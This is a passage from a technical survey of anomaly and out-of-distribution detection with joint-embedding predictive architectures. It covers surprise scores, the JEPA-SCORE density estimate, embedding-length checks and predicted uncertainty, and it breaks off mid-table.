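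Xu and Cai compared the global and local judgments on 150 pairs, using a small V-JEPA trained on recordings from children's head cameras. The global judgment was right for 44% of the pairs and the local one for 47%, both below the chance level of 50%. Both were right for 47 pairs and both were wrong for 60. Only the local judgment was right for 24 pairs, and only the global one for 19, so they disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. For 19 of the 66 pairs that the global judgment got right, then, the prediction error at the place where the violation happened did not support the right answer.

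These counts come from an early stage of training. By the end, the two judgments disagreed on only about 11% of pairs, but accuracy was still close to 50%, so their agreement does not show that either is right. Restricting the error to the marked region does not reliably improve accuracy. On videos that test whether objects move continuously, it raised the accuracy of a large V-JEPA from about 68% to 73% but lowered that of the model trained by Su and colleagues from about 80% to 54%.

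In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a larger error for the possible event than for the impossible one at the point where the violation took place. Xu and Cai suspect that the object moved only in the possible video, and that motion is harder to predict than stillness. They have not tested this explanation.

Results on GRASP are consistent with it. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued training V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of driving, robots and people, together with measurements such as vehicle speed and joint angles. The network learned to recover these measurements from the video, which was its only input during testing. Time-JEPA chose correctly in 57.8% of GRASP pairs, averaged over eight physical principles, where chance is 50%. The original model scored 50.7%, and a control trained on the same additional video without the measurements scored 55.6%, so most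 of the gain came from the additional video. Each figure comes from a single training run.

These averages hide very large differences between principles:

| What the videos test | Original model | Control | Time-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Solidity | 82.4% | 80.5% | 86.7% |
| Object permanence | 56.5% | 65.9% | 70.1% |
| Continuity | 55.1% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| Color constancy | 32.4% | 59.0% | 53.1% |
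| Gravity | 42.5% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| Inertia | 36.3% | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Collision | 0.0% | 1.6% | 10.9% |

In all 128 collision pairs, the original model's surprise was at least as high for the possible video. A model that had learned nothing about collisions would be right about half the time, so the score is consistently biased in the wrong direction. In the impossible collisions, an object stays still after another one hits it. If a still object is easier to predict than one that bounces away, the impossible video will have the lower error. The same reasoning may apply to gravity, where the impossible object fails to fall. It is less clear why the model scores below chance on inertia, because the impossible object there changes its motion for no reason.

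An alarm based on this score would classify an object that should move but doesn't as especially normal. Reversing the score would correct the results for collisions but make those for support wrong, so an engineer would have to know in advance which kind of violation to expect.

### Alarms for driving, crime and reactors

*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) tested whether high surprise identifies complex scenes, using 1,322 five-second driving scenes. The input was the position, speed, heading and type of the car and up to 20 other road users. A small JEPA encoded the first half of each scene and predicted the embedding of the second half. Scenes counted as complex if they had labels such as unprotected turns or nearby pedestrians, and 43.6% did.

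The main measure is average precision. To compute it, one ranks the scenes from most to least surprising, finds the share of complex scenes in the ranking down to and including each complex scene, and averages these shares. A random order gives about 0.436. For comparison, Jaiswal scored the scenes with an untrained network, with a JEPA that collapsed because it lacked the running-average encoder, and with the error of a prediction that every road user keeps its current velocity.

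| Score | Complex scenes in the top 5% | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained JEPA | 56.1% | 0.512 |
| Untrained network | 65.2% | 0.489 |
| Collapsed JEPA | 47.0% | 0.475 |
| Constant velocity | 50.0% | 0.438 |
| Random order | 43.6% | 0.436 |

The trained model has the best average precision, but the untrained network achieves about 70% of the trained model's improvement over chance. Of the 66 scenes with the highest surprise, which an engineer would look at first, 43 were complex for the untrained network and 37 for the trained model. Jaiswal attributes the untrained network's lead to sampling variance. A difference of six scenes may well be luck, but so may the trained model's small advantage in average precision, and both need a larger test. The evaluation also covered all 1,322 scenes, about four fifths of which were used for training.

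Some of the individual scores raise safety concerns. Scenes with several pedestrians nearby had the second-lowest average surprise of the 58 labels, at 1.521, about the same as standing in traffic. Stopping at a traffic light with no car in front had the highest, at 2.008. The model is not necessarily wrong, since pedestrians on a sidewalk may be easy to predict. But a predictable scene can still be dangerous, and a complex scene can be familiar when nearly half of the training scenes are complex.

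*Latent Clarity* (2026) uses surprise to decide when to look for a crime in surveillance video. It computes the mean and standard deviation of V-JEPA 2's prediction errors on calm footage, and opens a gate when the error is more than two standard deviations above the mean. A classifier then assigns the window to one of 14 categories. On windows where the gate was open, its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 29.3% as the windows moved further ahead of the crime. Guessing among 14 equally common categories would give about 7%. These figures don't measure how many crimes the gate catches or how often it opens when there is no crime. The calm footage was also chosen from windows at least three seconds before the annotated start of the crime, and a live system has no such annotation.

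In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on simulated data from the normal operation of a small nuclear reactor, then added disturbances to the temperature readings, heat removal and power. They compared prediction error with three other scores from the same encoder. One of these, the distance from an embedding to its nearest neighbors among the embeddings of normal operation, gave the best balance between catching disturbances and accepting normal data. It was also the most consistent across types of fault.

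A likely reason is that prediction error measures whether the present follows from the recent past, while distance measures how far the embedding is from normal operation. If a temperature sensor starts to read 20 degrees too high and stays there, the jump raises the prediction error, but each later reading follows from the one before, so the error can return to normal. The embedding may still be far from anything in normal operation, which would keep the distance high. Grosvenor and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and do not present it as a result fit for a real reactor. In their planned control system, a high prediction error only takes authority away from the learned model, and a separate physics simulation decides whether an action is safe.

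### Randomness raises the error as much as novelty does

Part of the weakness of these alarms comes from the score itself. In the earlier example of the car at a fork, where left and right have the embeddings −1 and +1, a predictor that always answers g has an average squared error of

½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1

This is smallest at g = 0, where both real outcomes have a surprise of 1 and the outcome 0, which never happens, has a surprise of 0. A threshold below 1 flags every normal outcome, and a threshold above 1 accepts the impossible one. The AUROC for detecting the impossible outcome is 0. More training data would not help, because g = 0 is already the best single prediction.

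V-JEPA is trained with absolute instead of squared error, but the problem remains. If −1 and +1 are equally likely, the average absolute error is 1 for every g between −1 and +1, so every prediction in that range is equally good. If −1 happens 60% of the time, the best prediction is −1. The outcome +1, which happens 40% of the time, then has a surprise of 2, while the impossible outcome 0 has a surprise of 1.

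Randomness also varies between scenes, which is one reason a single threshold works badly. On an empty road, the two outcomes might be −0.1 and +0.1, so normal events have a squared error of 0.01. At a busy intersection, they might be −1 and +1, with a squared error of 1. A new kind of event that misses the prediction by 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49. That is 49 times the normal value on the empty road but only about half the normal value at the intersection, where an alarm is probably more useful.

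Subtracting each scene's usual error would help with the second problem but not with the impossible outcome at 0, because its error is already the lowest possible. A model that predicts a distribution can in principle assign high probability to −1 and +1 and low probability to 0.

### The units depend on the model

Surprise, like other energies, has no common scale across models. V-JEPA's average surprise of about 0.57 on IntPhys videos therefore can't be compared directly with the average scores for Jaiswal's driving labels, which ranged from 1.4 to 2.0.

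The coordinates of one embedding can also differ in scale. Suppose one coordinate usually has an error of 0.01 and another an error of 1. If the error in the first rises tenfold, the total rises only from 1.01 to 1.10, which ordinary variation in the second coordinate would hide. *Dreamcatcher* (2026), which uses V-JEPA 2's surprise to decide which parts of a long video to store, therefore divides the error in each coordinate by a typical value for that coordinate. In the example, the normalized errors become 10 and 1, so the change is obvious. The method also caps each normalized error so no single coordinate can dominate the score.

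Dreamcatcher adjusts the typical error values during the video because the scale of the errors drifts. This makes sense for deciding what to store, but an alarm based on it could miss conditions that worsen slowly, because the typical error would rise with them and the normalized surprise might stay near 1 throughout. A fixed reference from normal operation would show the change, but it would need to be measured again for every new model and probably for every new camera.

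### Changes that the encoder discards

Surprise also misses changes in anything the encoder discards. If an encoder discards color, a red ball that turns blue in mid-air produces the same surprise as one that stays red.

V-JEPA failed to beat untrained networks on color changes in GRASP, as one would expect from such an encoder. This does not prove that the encoder is of this kind, because the embedding could contain color information that the predictor does not use well. The original model in the Time-JEPA study scored 32.4% on color, which is far enough below 50% to suggest that its error did respond to color, or to something that changed along with it, but in the wrong direction.

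*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) shows that useful information can be lost inside the encoder. On the IntPhys test, embeddings from the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 gave better results than those from the last layers. The paper suggests that the last layers serve the training task of predicting embeddings, which does not necessarily require information about individual objects. An engineer building an alarm could therefore try the middle layers, but would need examples of the events it should detect to choose which layer to use.

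The training objective can favor discarding information. In the example with two futures, an encoder that gave both outcomes the embedding 0 would reduce the prediction error from 1 to 0. A designer would want this for leaves that move left or right in the wind, since it removes false alarms, but for a pedestrian who may step left or right it would remove information that a driving system needs. The regularizers that prevent collapse keep the embeddings varied, but they do not specify which differences the encoder should keep.

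## Estimating data density from the embeddings themselves

To compute surprise, a JEPA has to predict an embedding and then observe it. In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) propose a score that needs only a single image and a trained encoder. They argue that an encoder whose embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution must have learned the density of its training data, and that this density can be recovered from how the encoder stretches its inputs. However, they leave out a term that matters for unfamiliar inputs, and no one has yet shown how well the score detects such inputs in images. The length of the embedding takes much less compute and has published AUROCs, but it misses some changes completely. Even a perfect density estimate would have the weaknesses of density described earlier.

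### How stretching reveals density

Suppose 90% of the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 1 and 2. To produce embeddings spread evenly between 0 and 1, an encoder must map the first interval to the range from 0 to 0.9 and the second to the range from 0.9 to 1. Its slope in each interval then equals the data density there, which is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

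For images, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. This matrix contains the rate at which each coordinate of the embedding changes with each pixel value. Its singular values σ_1 to σ_K are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes in K perpendicular directions, and their product is the change in volume. If every input has its own embedding, the change-of-variables formula gives the density p of the data as

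p(x) = q(f(x)) × σ_1(x) × … × σ_K(x)

where f(x) is the embedding of x and q is the density of the embeddings.

Balestriero and colleagues then treat q as a constant. The embeddings follow a standard Gaussian, and in many dimensions its samples nearly all lie at about the same distance from the center, as in the earlier example. The embeddings are therefore spread almost evenly over a sphere, and taking logarithms leaves

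log p(x) ≈ log σ_1(x) + … + log σ_K(x) + constant

Balestriero and colleagues call this sum of logarithms the JEPA-SCORE. It is high for familiar inputs, so minus the score acts as an energy.

### Synthetic mixtures, digits and galaxies

Balestriero and colleagues tested the score on artificial data from mixtures of Gaussians, whose true density they could compute. They varied the input dimensions from 64 to 512 and the number of samples from 512 to 4,096. The correlation between the score and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, so a linear fit to the score would account for 41% to 88% of the variation in log-density. The correlation generally rose with more samples, but with 256 dimensions it fell from 0.82 with 512 samples to 0.76 with 4,096.

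They also computed the score for 5,000 images from each of several datasets, using large pretrained encoders such as DINOv2 and I-JEPA (a JEPA for still images). Histograms show lower scores for galaxies and handwritten digits than for ImageNet photographs, especially with encoders trained on data beyond ImageNet. The paper gives no AUROC or error rate. Galaxies and digits are also easy cases. Most of each image is black, so average brightness alone would probably separate many of them from photographs.

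Within one ImageNet class, four encoders gave the highest and lowest scores to mostly the same images. In bird classes, the high-scoring images show birds in flight and the low-scoring ones show birds sitting. This pattern might reflect how common such pictures are. It might instead reflect how simple the backgrounds are, since a flying bird usually appears against plain sky.

### Inputs that share an embedding

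Real encoders do not give every input its own embedding. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and its embedding may have only 256, so many different images can share an embedding. The change-of-variables formula then fixes only a sum over all the inputs with the same embedding. The density within each such group remains undetermined, a limitation acknowledged in Lemma 2 of the paper.

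Suppose just two inputs share an embedding and have densities of 0.8 and 0.2. Call the product of the singular values at each input its volume factor, and suppose the target distribution requires that

0.8 / (volume factor of the common input) + 0.2 / (volume factor of the rare input) = 1

Volume factors of 1.6 and 0.4 satisfy this and rank the inputs correctly. Factors of 0.9 and 1.8 also satisfy it, but they make the rare input look twice as common as the other. Both encoders would produce the same distribution of embeddings, so a regularizer that depends only on this distribution could not distinguish them.

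The worst case is an input that never occurs in the training data. Its density is 0, so its term in the sum is 0 whatever its volume factor, and the formula doesn't restrict the encoder's Jacobian at that input.

Balestriero and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by assuming that inputs share an embedding only when they are views of the same original image, such as crops or blurred copies. A JEPA learns to give such views similar embeddings. Under this assumption, the score can estimate the density of the originals. The assumption is reasonable for the alterations used in training, but an unfamiliar object can still share an embedding with a familiar one if the encoder ignores the features that distinguish them.

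### An encoder for which the score is constant

A simple case that Balestriero and colleagues do not discuss shows that the score can fail even when every input has its own embedding. The data are Gaussian, with two independent measurements that have means of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A linear encoder whitens the data by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, so the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian exactly.

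The singular values of this encoder are 0.5 and 2 at every input, so the JEPA-SCORE is always log 0.5 + log 2 = 0. An input of (2, 0.5) is one standard deviation from the mean in each measurement, and an input of (20, 0) is ten standard deviations from the mean in the first. The first input is more probable by a factor of exp(49), but both score 0. The score's AUROC for detecting any kind of unfamiliar input would be 0.5.

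The missing information is in the embeddings, (1, 1) and (10, 0), whose lengths are 1.4 and 10. The full formula, which *NAE* (2026) gives for autoencoders, has a separate term for the density of the embedding. For a standard Gaussian, this term is minus half the squared length, plus a constant. The JEPA-SCORE omits it because the embeddings of familiar inputs all have about the same length in high dimensions, but an out-of-distribution detector also has to work for inputs whose embeddings are longer or shorter.

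Even with 1,000 measurements, whitening gives every input the same JEPA-SCORE. The extra measurements also make the length less sensitive to a single odd one. If one measurement is ten standard deviations from its mean and the others are ordinary, the squared length averages 1,099 instead of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs would catch about 70% of these outliers.

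The same calculation suggests why the score could do well on mixtures. Suppose the data have 64 dimensions and form two equally common clusters, one twice as wide as the other. Typical log-densities in the two clusters differ by 64 log 2, or about 44, while the standard deviation within each cluster is only about 5.7. A score that identified the cluster but was constant within it would have a correlation of 0.97 with the true log-density. The paper does not describe its clusters, so it is unclear whether this explains its results, but a score can correlate highly with density on a mixture without detecting any outliers within a cluster.

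### LeJEPA and its regularizer

Older JEPAs avoid collapse with methods that do not specify a distribution for the embeddings. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) make the Gaussian an explicit target. They choose it to limit error on later tasks, which a designer often does not know in advance, rather than to aid detection. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, embeddings with equal variance in all directions avoid extra error on the least favorable task. Among such distributions, they identify the Gaussian as the best for the nonlinear methods they analyze.

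Comparing a cloud of points with a Gaussian directly is difficult in hundreds of dimensions. LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, therefore compares one-dimensional projections:

1. Choose many random directions.
2. Project the embeddings of a training batch onto each direction, which gives one number per image.
3. Compute the characteristic function of these numbers, which is the average of exp(itu) over the projected values u for each frequency t.
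4. Penalize its squared distance from exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian.

At t = 1, a standard Gaussian gives 0.61 and a Gaussian with a variance of 2 gives 0.37, so the penalty detects the excess variance. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution is a standard Gaussian if its projection in every direction is one. But training uses a limited number of directions and images at each step.

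### What an ideal LeJEPA would recover

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under strong assumptions, LeJEPA recovers the hidden variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed. The variables must be independent standard Gaussians, the embedding must have as many dimensions as there are variables, and each variable must be correlated between the two states shown in a training pair. Under these conditions, any encoder that minimizes the prediction loss while keeping its embeddings Gaussian outputs the hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

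The prediction loss favors linear features because nonlinear distortions are harder to predict. One can split any function of a Gaussian variable into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the two states, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of only 0.81.

A rotation preserves length, so in this ideal case an unusually long embedding means an unusual hidden state. The JEPA-SCORE would not reflect this. The encoder reverses the process that turned the hidden state into an image, and its Jacobian depends only on how that process stretches or compresses. The state's probability affects only the length term, which the JEPA-SCORE omits, as in the whitening example.

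Klindt and colleagues also bound the average squared error when training is imperfect, but bounding an average over familiar data does little to limit the error on rare states. If the bound is 0.11 and one state in 10,000 is of a rare kind, the average squared error on the rare states could be 1,100 and the bound would still hold.

They also prove that, among worlds that satisfy their other assumptions, only Gaussian variables guarantee this linear recovery. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, find that the Gaussian is not special in general. Some variables lie on other shapes, such as directions on a sphere or the angles of a two-joint robot arm on a torus. An encoder can recover directions that are evenly spread over a sphere if its training target is the same sphere. In their experiments, a target with the wrong shape distorted the hidden states.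 A target on a sphere also gives every embedding the same length, so length could not be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs in that case.

### Collapsed embeddings that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg can accept embeddings that are far from the target. They created batches of 256 artificial 64-dimensional embeddings, confined them to 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg, much as training would. A statistical test based on SIGReg accepted every batch, and SIGReg was even lower for these batches than for real Gaussian samples. When the embeddings were confined to 32 dimensions, the test still accepted 90% of the batches.

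Larger batches helped SIGReg detect the collapse, but more random directions did not. In a Gaussian with 16 of its 64 dimensions missing, the variance of a projection depends on the direction, and the variance of this quantity across directions is about 0.010. Random sampling also makes the measured variance differ between directions, even for a perfect Gaussian, and this adds a variance of about 2 divided by the batch size. For 256 images that is 0.008, so the two effects are hard to separate. For 1,024 images it is 0.002, and SIGReg rejected the collapsed batches.

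Trained LeJEPA encoders show the problem too. Das and Chaudhari report that the effective number of dimensions stays well below the nominal one throughout training, and their results suggest that batch size is the limit in their setting. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) also reports LeJEPA embeddings that collapsed into fewer dimensions, but attributes this to the number of random directions needed to detect a deviation, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Balestriero and LeCun had argued that random projections avoid this problem. If either explanation is right, a low SIGReg loss doesn't guarantee Gaussian embeddings.

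Missing dimensions can also affect the JEPA-SCORE directly. A singular value of 0 has no logarithm, so the published code raises any singular value below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, whose natural logarithm is −13.8. If the same directions are missing for every input, this only adds a constant. But if one image has ten more missing directions than another, those ten lower its score by 138 compared with what it would be if their singular values were 1. Balestriero and colleagues report that their results depend little on this minimum.

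### The length of the embedding as an alarm

Das and Chaudhari also show that LeJEPA's prediction loss conflicts with its regularizer. The regularizer pushes the embeddings toward a Gaussian, in which an embedding's length is independent of its direction. But the prediction loss is proportional to the sum over images of the squared length times the disagreement between the directions of the image's views. Suppose a clear image has a disagreement of 0.1, an ambiguous one has 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the longer embedding to the clear image makes the sum 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, while giving it to the ambiguous image makes the sum 1.7. Training therefore favors short embeddings for images whose views disagree, such as those in which the object is partly hidden.

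Das and Chaudhari proposed another regularizer, PolarReg, which gives the lengths and directions of embeddings the distributions they would have in a Gaussian but allows length and direction to depend on each other. They then flagged images as unfamiliar if their embeddings were too short, on the theory that views of such images also disagree. The encoder had learned from ImageNet without labels and produced 256-dimensional embeddings. They compared 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with altered copies and with images from other fields.

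| Images to detect | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Slightly blurred photographs (1 pixel) | 0.50 |
| Heavily blurred photographs (4 pixels) | 0.76 |
| Contrast reduced to a half | 0.50 |
| Contrast reduced to a tenth | 0.76 |
| Photographs averaged over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 0.90 |
| Photographs averaged over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | 0.99 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| Aerial scenes | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
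| Abdominal CT scans | 0.91 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |

The two results of 0.50 probably come from the training method, which randomly blurs images and changes their contrast so that the encoder learns to ignore such changes. This is desirable if the next stage still works on slightly blurred images, but an engineer could not use the check to detect a lens going out of focus.

The results for other fields are less impressive than they look, because an X-ray hardly resembles an ordinary photograph. If the lengths in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.80 means that a threshold accepting 95% of the photographs also accepts about two thirds of the galaxies. The test did not include new kinds of everyday objects, which are usually harder to detect, or compare length with the JEPA-SCORE or other detectors.

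One advantage of the method is that the threshold is known before training. In a 256-dimensional Gaussian the typical length is 16, and 5% of embeddings are shorter than about 14.8. But flagging embeddings below that length gives a 5% false alarm rate only if the embedding lengths of new images of familiar kinds follow the target distribution, and the AUROCs do not measure whether they do.

In the whitening example, the outlier had a long embedding, so a check for short embeddings would treat it as especially familiar. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) supports Das and Chaudhari's choice for some other encoders. CIFAR-10 encoders trained with SimCLR or SimSiam, which compare only the directions of embeddings, produced slightly shorter embeddings for new CIFAR-10 images than for training images, and much shorter ones for CIFAR-100 images. Checking for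 both unusually short and unusually long embeddings would cover both cases, but would divide the permitted false alarms between them.

Adding the omitted length term back to the JEPA-SCORE would therefore not necessarily improve detection, because that term raises the score of shorter embeddings. With 256 dimensions, reducing an embedding's length from 16 to 12 raises its log-density by 56, although a typicality test would flag the shorter embedding.

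Embedding length may also help a system decide when to abstain. A classifier built on the PolarReg encoder correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

### Cost, rare images and rare cells

Computing an embedding's length requires only the encoder's ordinary output, but computing the JEPA-SCORE requires the whole Jacobian. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and an embedding with 256 dimensions, this matrix has about 38.5 million entries. The usual way to compute it takes one backward pass for each of the 256 coordinates, and the singular values must then be calculated. This much computation is a serious obstacle for an alarm that must check every frame of a video.

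In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) reduce the computation with a randomized method that estimates only about ten of the largest singular values. They use the score to steer an image generator toward rare images. Their error bound allows a large error when most singular values are left out, but they found the smaller ones change little from image to image. They still list the extra computation as a limitation.

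Of the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores under DINOv2, and therefore the rarest by their measure, 60% were birds and 24% were airplanes, and many showed ostriches or stealth aircraft. Steering lowered the average score of generated ImageNet pictures from −102 to −242, but this is not independent evidence of rarity because the steering directly minimizes an approximation of the score. A better test added generated faces to the training data of a facial-attribute classifier. This raised the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, from 0.746 to 0.775, but it measures the images' value as training data, not the detection of unfamiliar images.

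Like other energies, the scores have no common scale. The same set of generated images averaged −290 under a small DINOv2 encoder and −1,650 under a large one.

The best evidence for detection comes from biology. In *LeCellModel*, Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) trained a small network with SIGReg on the gene activity of individual cells. They estimate that calculating the Jacobian of a transformer with more than 100 million parameters would take about 2,000 times as much computation per cell as it does for their network. In their main test, between 1% and 10% of the white blood cells in the training data had received a signaling protein, and they tested whether the score could identify these cells without labels.

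For one combination of protein and cell type, JEPA-SCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 at all four proportions of treated cells. A standard nearest-neighbor distance method started higher, at 0.86, but fell to 0.75 as the treated cells became more common and formed their own dense group. JEPA-SCORE had the best results on three of the four combinations whenever treated cells made up at least 3% of the data, but at 1% another method was better on three of the four. Each result comes from a single training run.

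Distance measures in the network's embeddings gave reversed results on the three combinations with a clear biological response. In one case their AUROC was 0.27, while the JEPA-SCORE reached 0.84. One of these measures was the distance from the center, adjusted for the spread in each direction, which is nearly the same as length when the embeddings are close to a standard Gaussian. The treated cells therefore tended to lie near the center, like the unfamiliar images of Das and Chaudhari. The Jacobian can evidently contain useful information that looking for distant embeddings does not capture, although the whitening example shows that this is not always so.

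How well the score works also depends on the training method. The same Jacobian score computed from scVI, a standard model for such data, had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the network trained with SIGReg. Replacing SIGReg with VICReg lowered the AUROC by 0.03 on average for one of the two proteins.

Karin and colleagues do not treat the score as a calibrated density. Across cell types, it mostly reflects how common each type is in the dataset, so they compare cells only within a type. They also cannot yet tell truly rare cells from cells the model is uncertain about. The treated cells were in the training data, so the test measured detection of rare inputs. They leave open how the score behaves on cells unlike any in training.

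## Predicting a distribution of embeddings, and ensembles of predictors

A JEPA that predicts a single embedding doesn't indicate how reliable its prediction is. Researchers have tried to fix this by training the model to predict a distribution of embeddings, or by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. In four papers from 2026, joint-embedding models predict distributions. Two of the papers compare the predicted uncertainty with actual errors, with mixed results, and none of the four tests it on out-of-distribution inputs. Disagreement between predictors is in principle a better sign that an input is unfamiliar, but in a widely used world model it decreased during long predictions while the true error grew.

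### One variance for every prediction

Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, shows that training a JEPA on squared error amounts to fitting a Gaussian. (VJEPA, short for variational JEPA, is a different model from the video model V-JEPA.) If the target embedding s_y has d dimensions and follows a Gaussian with variance σ² around the prediction g(s_x), then

−log p(s_y | s_x) = ‖s_y − g(s_x)‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

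With a fixed σ², the first term is the squared error times a constant and the last term is a constant, so the predictor that minimizes the squared error also minimizes the whole expression. A JEPA trained with squared error is therefore already a probabilistic model, but its variance is the same for every input.

An engineer could estimate that variance from errors on held-out data, but it would still be a single number for all scenes. In the earlier driving example, normal events had a squared error of 0.01 on an empty road and 1 at a busy intersection. If the two scenes are equally common, the estimate is about 0.5, which is 50 times too high for the road and half of what it should be for the intersection.

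The alternative is a predictor that outputs a variance v along with its mean μ. The loss for each coordinate is then, up to a constant,

(s_y − μ)² / (2v) + ½ log v

The first term penalizes a small variance when the error is large, and the second penalizes a large variance. Their sum is lowest on average when v equals the average squared error, so the network should learn 0.01 for the road and 1 for the intersection. An event that differs from the prediction by 0.7 is then 7 standard deviations away on the road and 0.7 at the intersection. The same threshold can now be used for both scenes, although it still misses the event at the intersection.

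VJEPA trains a predictor of this kind. Its target encoder also outputs a distribution, and the loss adds β times the KL divergence between that distribution and a standard Gaussian. Such a term is important when the variance is learned, because shrinking all embeddings to a tenth of their size also shrinks the errors and variances, which lowers the prediction loss by 2.3 per coordinate without improving the predictions. Huang proves that the best solution is not collapsed, but the proof assumes that the target encoder gives different distributions to different inputs, which already rules out a collapsed target encoder.

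Huang's experiment used 20 simulated measurements that mixed a four-dimensional signal with a distracting random process. With the strongest distraction, a linear readout of VJEPA's predictions explained 87% of the variation in the signal, compared with 93% for a plain JEPA and 50% for a variational autoencoder. The experiment did not compare the predicted variances with actual errors, so it did not test the uncertainty. Huang warns that the variances become uncalibrated if β is too small and that the embeddings collapse if β is too large.

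### Several outcomes and the familiarity of the context

A learned variance does not solve the problem of the car at the fork, where the only possible outcomes are −1 and +1. The best single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its density is still highest at 0, an impossible outcome. Huang acknowledges this limitation of VJEPA, whose implementation uses a single Gaussian.

A second paper, Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, models both embeddings together. The loss then splits into two parts:

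−log p(s_x, s_y) = −log p(s_y | s_x) − log p(s_x)

The first part measures how well the target fits the context, as in VJEPA. The second measures how common the context embedding is. This could help with out-of-distribution detection, because a model of p(s_y | s_x) alone conditions on the context without measuring how unusual it is.

However, a single joint Gaussian still gives the same predicted variance for every input. If both embeddings are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of s_y given s_x is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, whatever s_x is. Huang therefore extends the model to mixtures of Gaussians, which can also represent several outcomes. For the fork, a mixture could put one Gaussian at −1 and another at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its density is about 1.0 at the two real outcomes and 0.000007 at the impossible one, so an alarm could distinguish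 them.

If the covariance of a joint density is computed during training from the same batch of embeddings that the loss scores, part of the loss becomes constant. In one dimension, this part is the average of s²/v, where v is the batch average of s². It equals 1 whatever the embeddings are, so it cannot train the encoders to make matching pairs agree. Huang's remedies include learning the mixture's centers as separate parameters.

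The experiments cover synthetic data with ambiguous targets, feature learning on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digit generation. They do not test calibration or out-of-distribution detection, so the possible advantage of scoring the context remains unmeasured.

### Drawing several guesses for a hidden region

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, did compare uncertainty with errors. Their model, S-JEPA, predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of a photograph. Like LeCun's proposal for the fork, it gives the predictor an extra input z for what the visible part leaves undetermined. The loss is

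‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β KL(q(z | s_x, s_y) ‖ p(z | s_x))

During training, z comes from a small network q that receives the embeddings of both the visible and the hidden parts. A second network, p, receives only the visible part's embedding and learns to match q. The KL term stops z from simply encoding the hidden part's embedding. Such a z would be useless after training, when only p is available. To measure uncertainty, Giakoumoglou and colleagues draw several values of z from p, make a prediction with each, and compute the variance of the predictions.

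They tested this variance on 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs. When they pooled patches from all the photographs, the rank correlation between variance and prediction error was 0.33 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Within single photographs, the correlation averaged only 0.16. The variance is therefore somewhat useful for identifying difficult predictions, but it is a poor guide to where in an image the errors are.

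The paper also tests whether S-JEPA's predicted spread is the right size. If it were, 5% of actual values would fall below the predicted 5% point, 10% below the 10% point, and so on. The observed percentages differed from these by an average of 18 percentage points. The gap for an ordinary JEPA, which predicts no spread, was 24 points, so S-JEPA's predictions were only moderately better and still much too confident. One likely reason is that the variance over z leaves out the error that remains when z is known.

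Multiplying all the spreads by one factor, fitted on 500 other photographs, reduced the gap to 7 points. The rescaled model also assigned the data a higher likelihood than a model with the same mean and a constant variance, so the differences in spread between photographs contain information. But all these photographs come from the same source as the training data, and the factor might be wrong for photographs from elsewhere.

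### Discarding the most uncertain cases

*Var-JEPA* (Gögl and Yau, 2026) turns the whole JEPA into a variational autoencoder. Its loss has five terms. Two measure how well decoders reconstruct the context and the target from their embeddings. Two keep the context embedding and the extra variable z close to standard Gaussians. The fifth is the KL divergence between the target embedding's distribution inferred from the target and the distribution the predictor gives without using the target. If both distributions were Gaussians with the same fixed variance σ², this term would be the usual squared error divided by 2σ².

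The reconstruction terms help prevent collapse. In Gögl and Yau's simulated data with two clusters, a linear classifier identified the correct cluster for 99.3% of the target embeddings with these terms, but for only 54.3% without them. Reconstruction also pushes the encoder to keep details that a JEPA would normally discard, which may help detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Gögl and Yau tested the uncertainty on tables of records. They trained classifiers on the embeddings, discarded the test records with the most uncertain embeddings, and scored the classifiers on the rest. The classifier is a plain neural network in the first three rows and a transformer in the last.

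| Data | Measure | All records | 10% discarded | 20% discarded | 50% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
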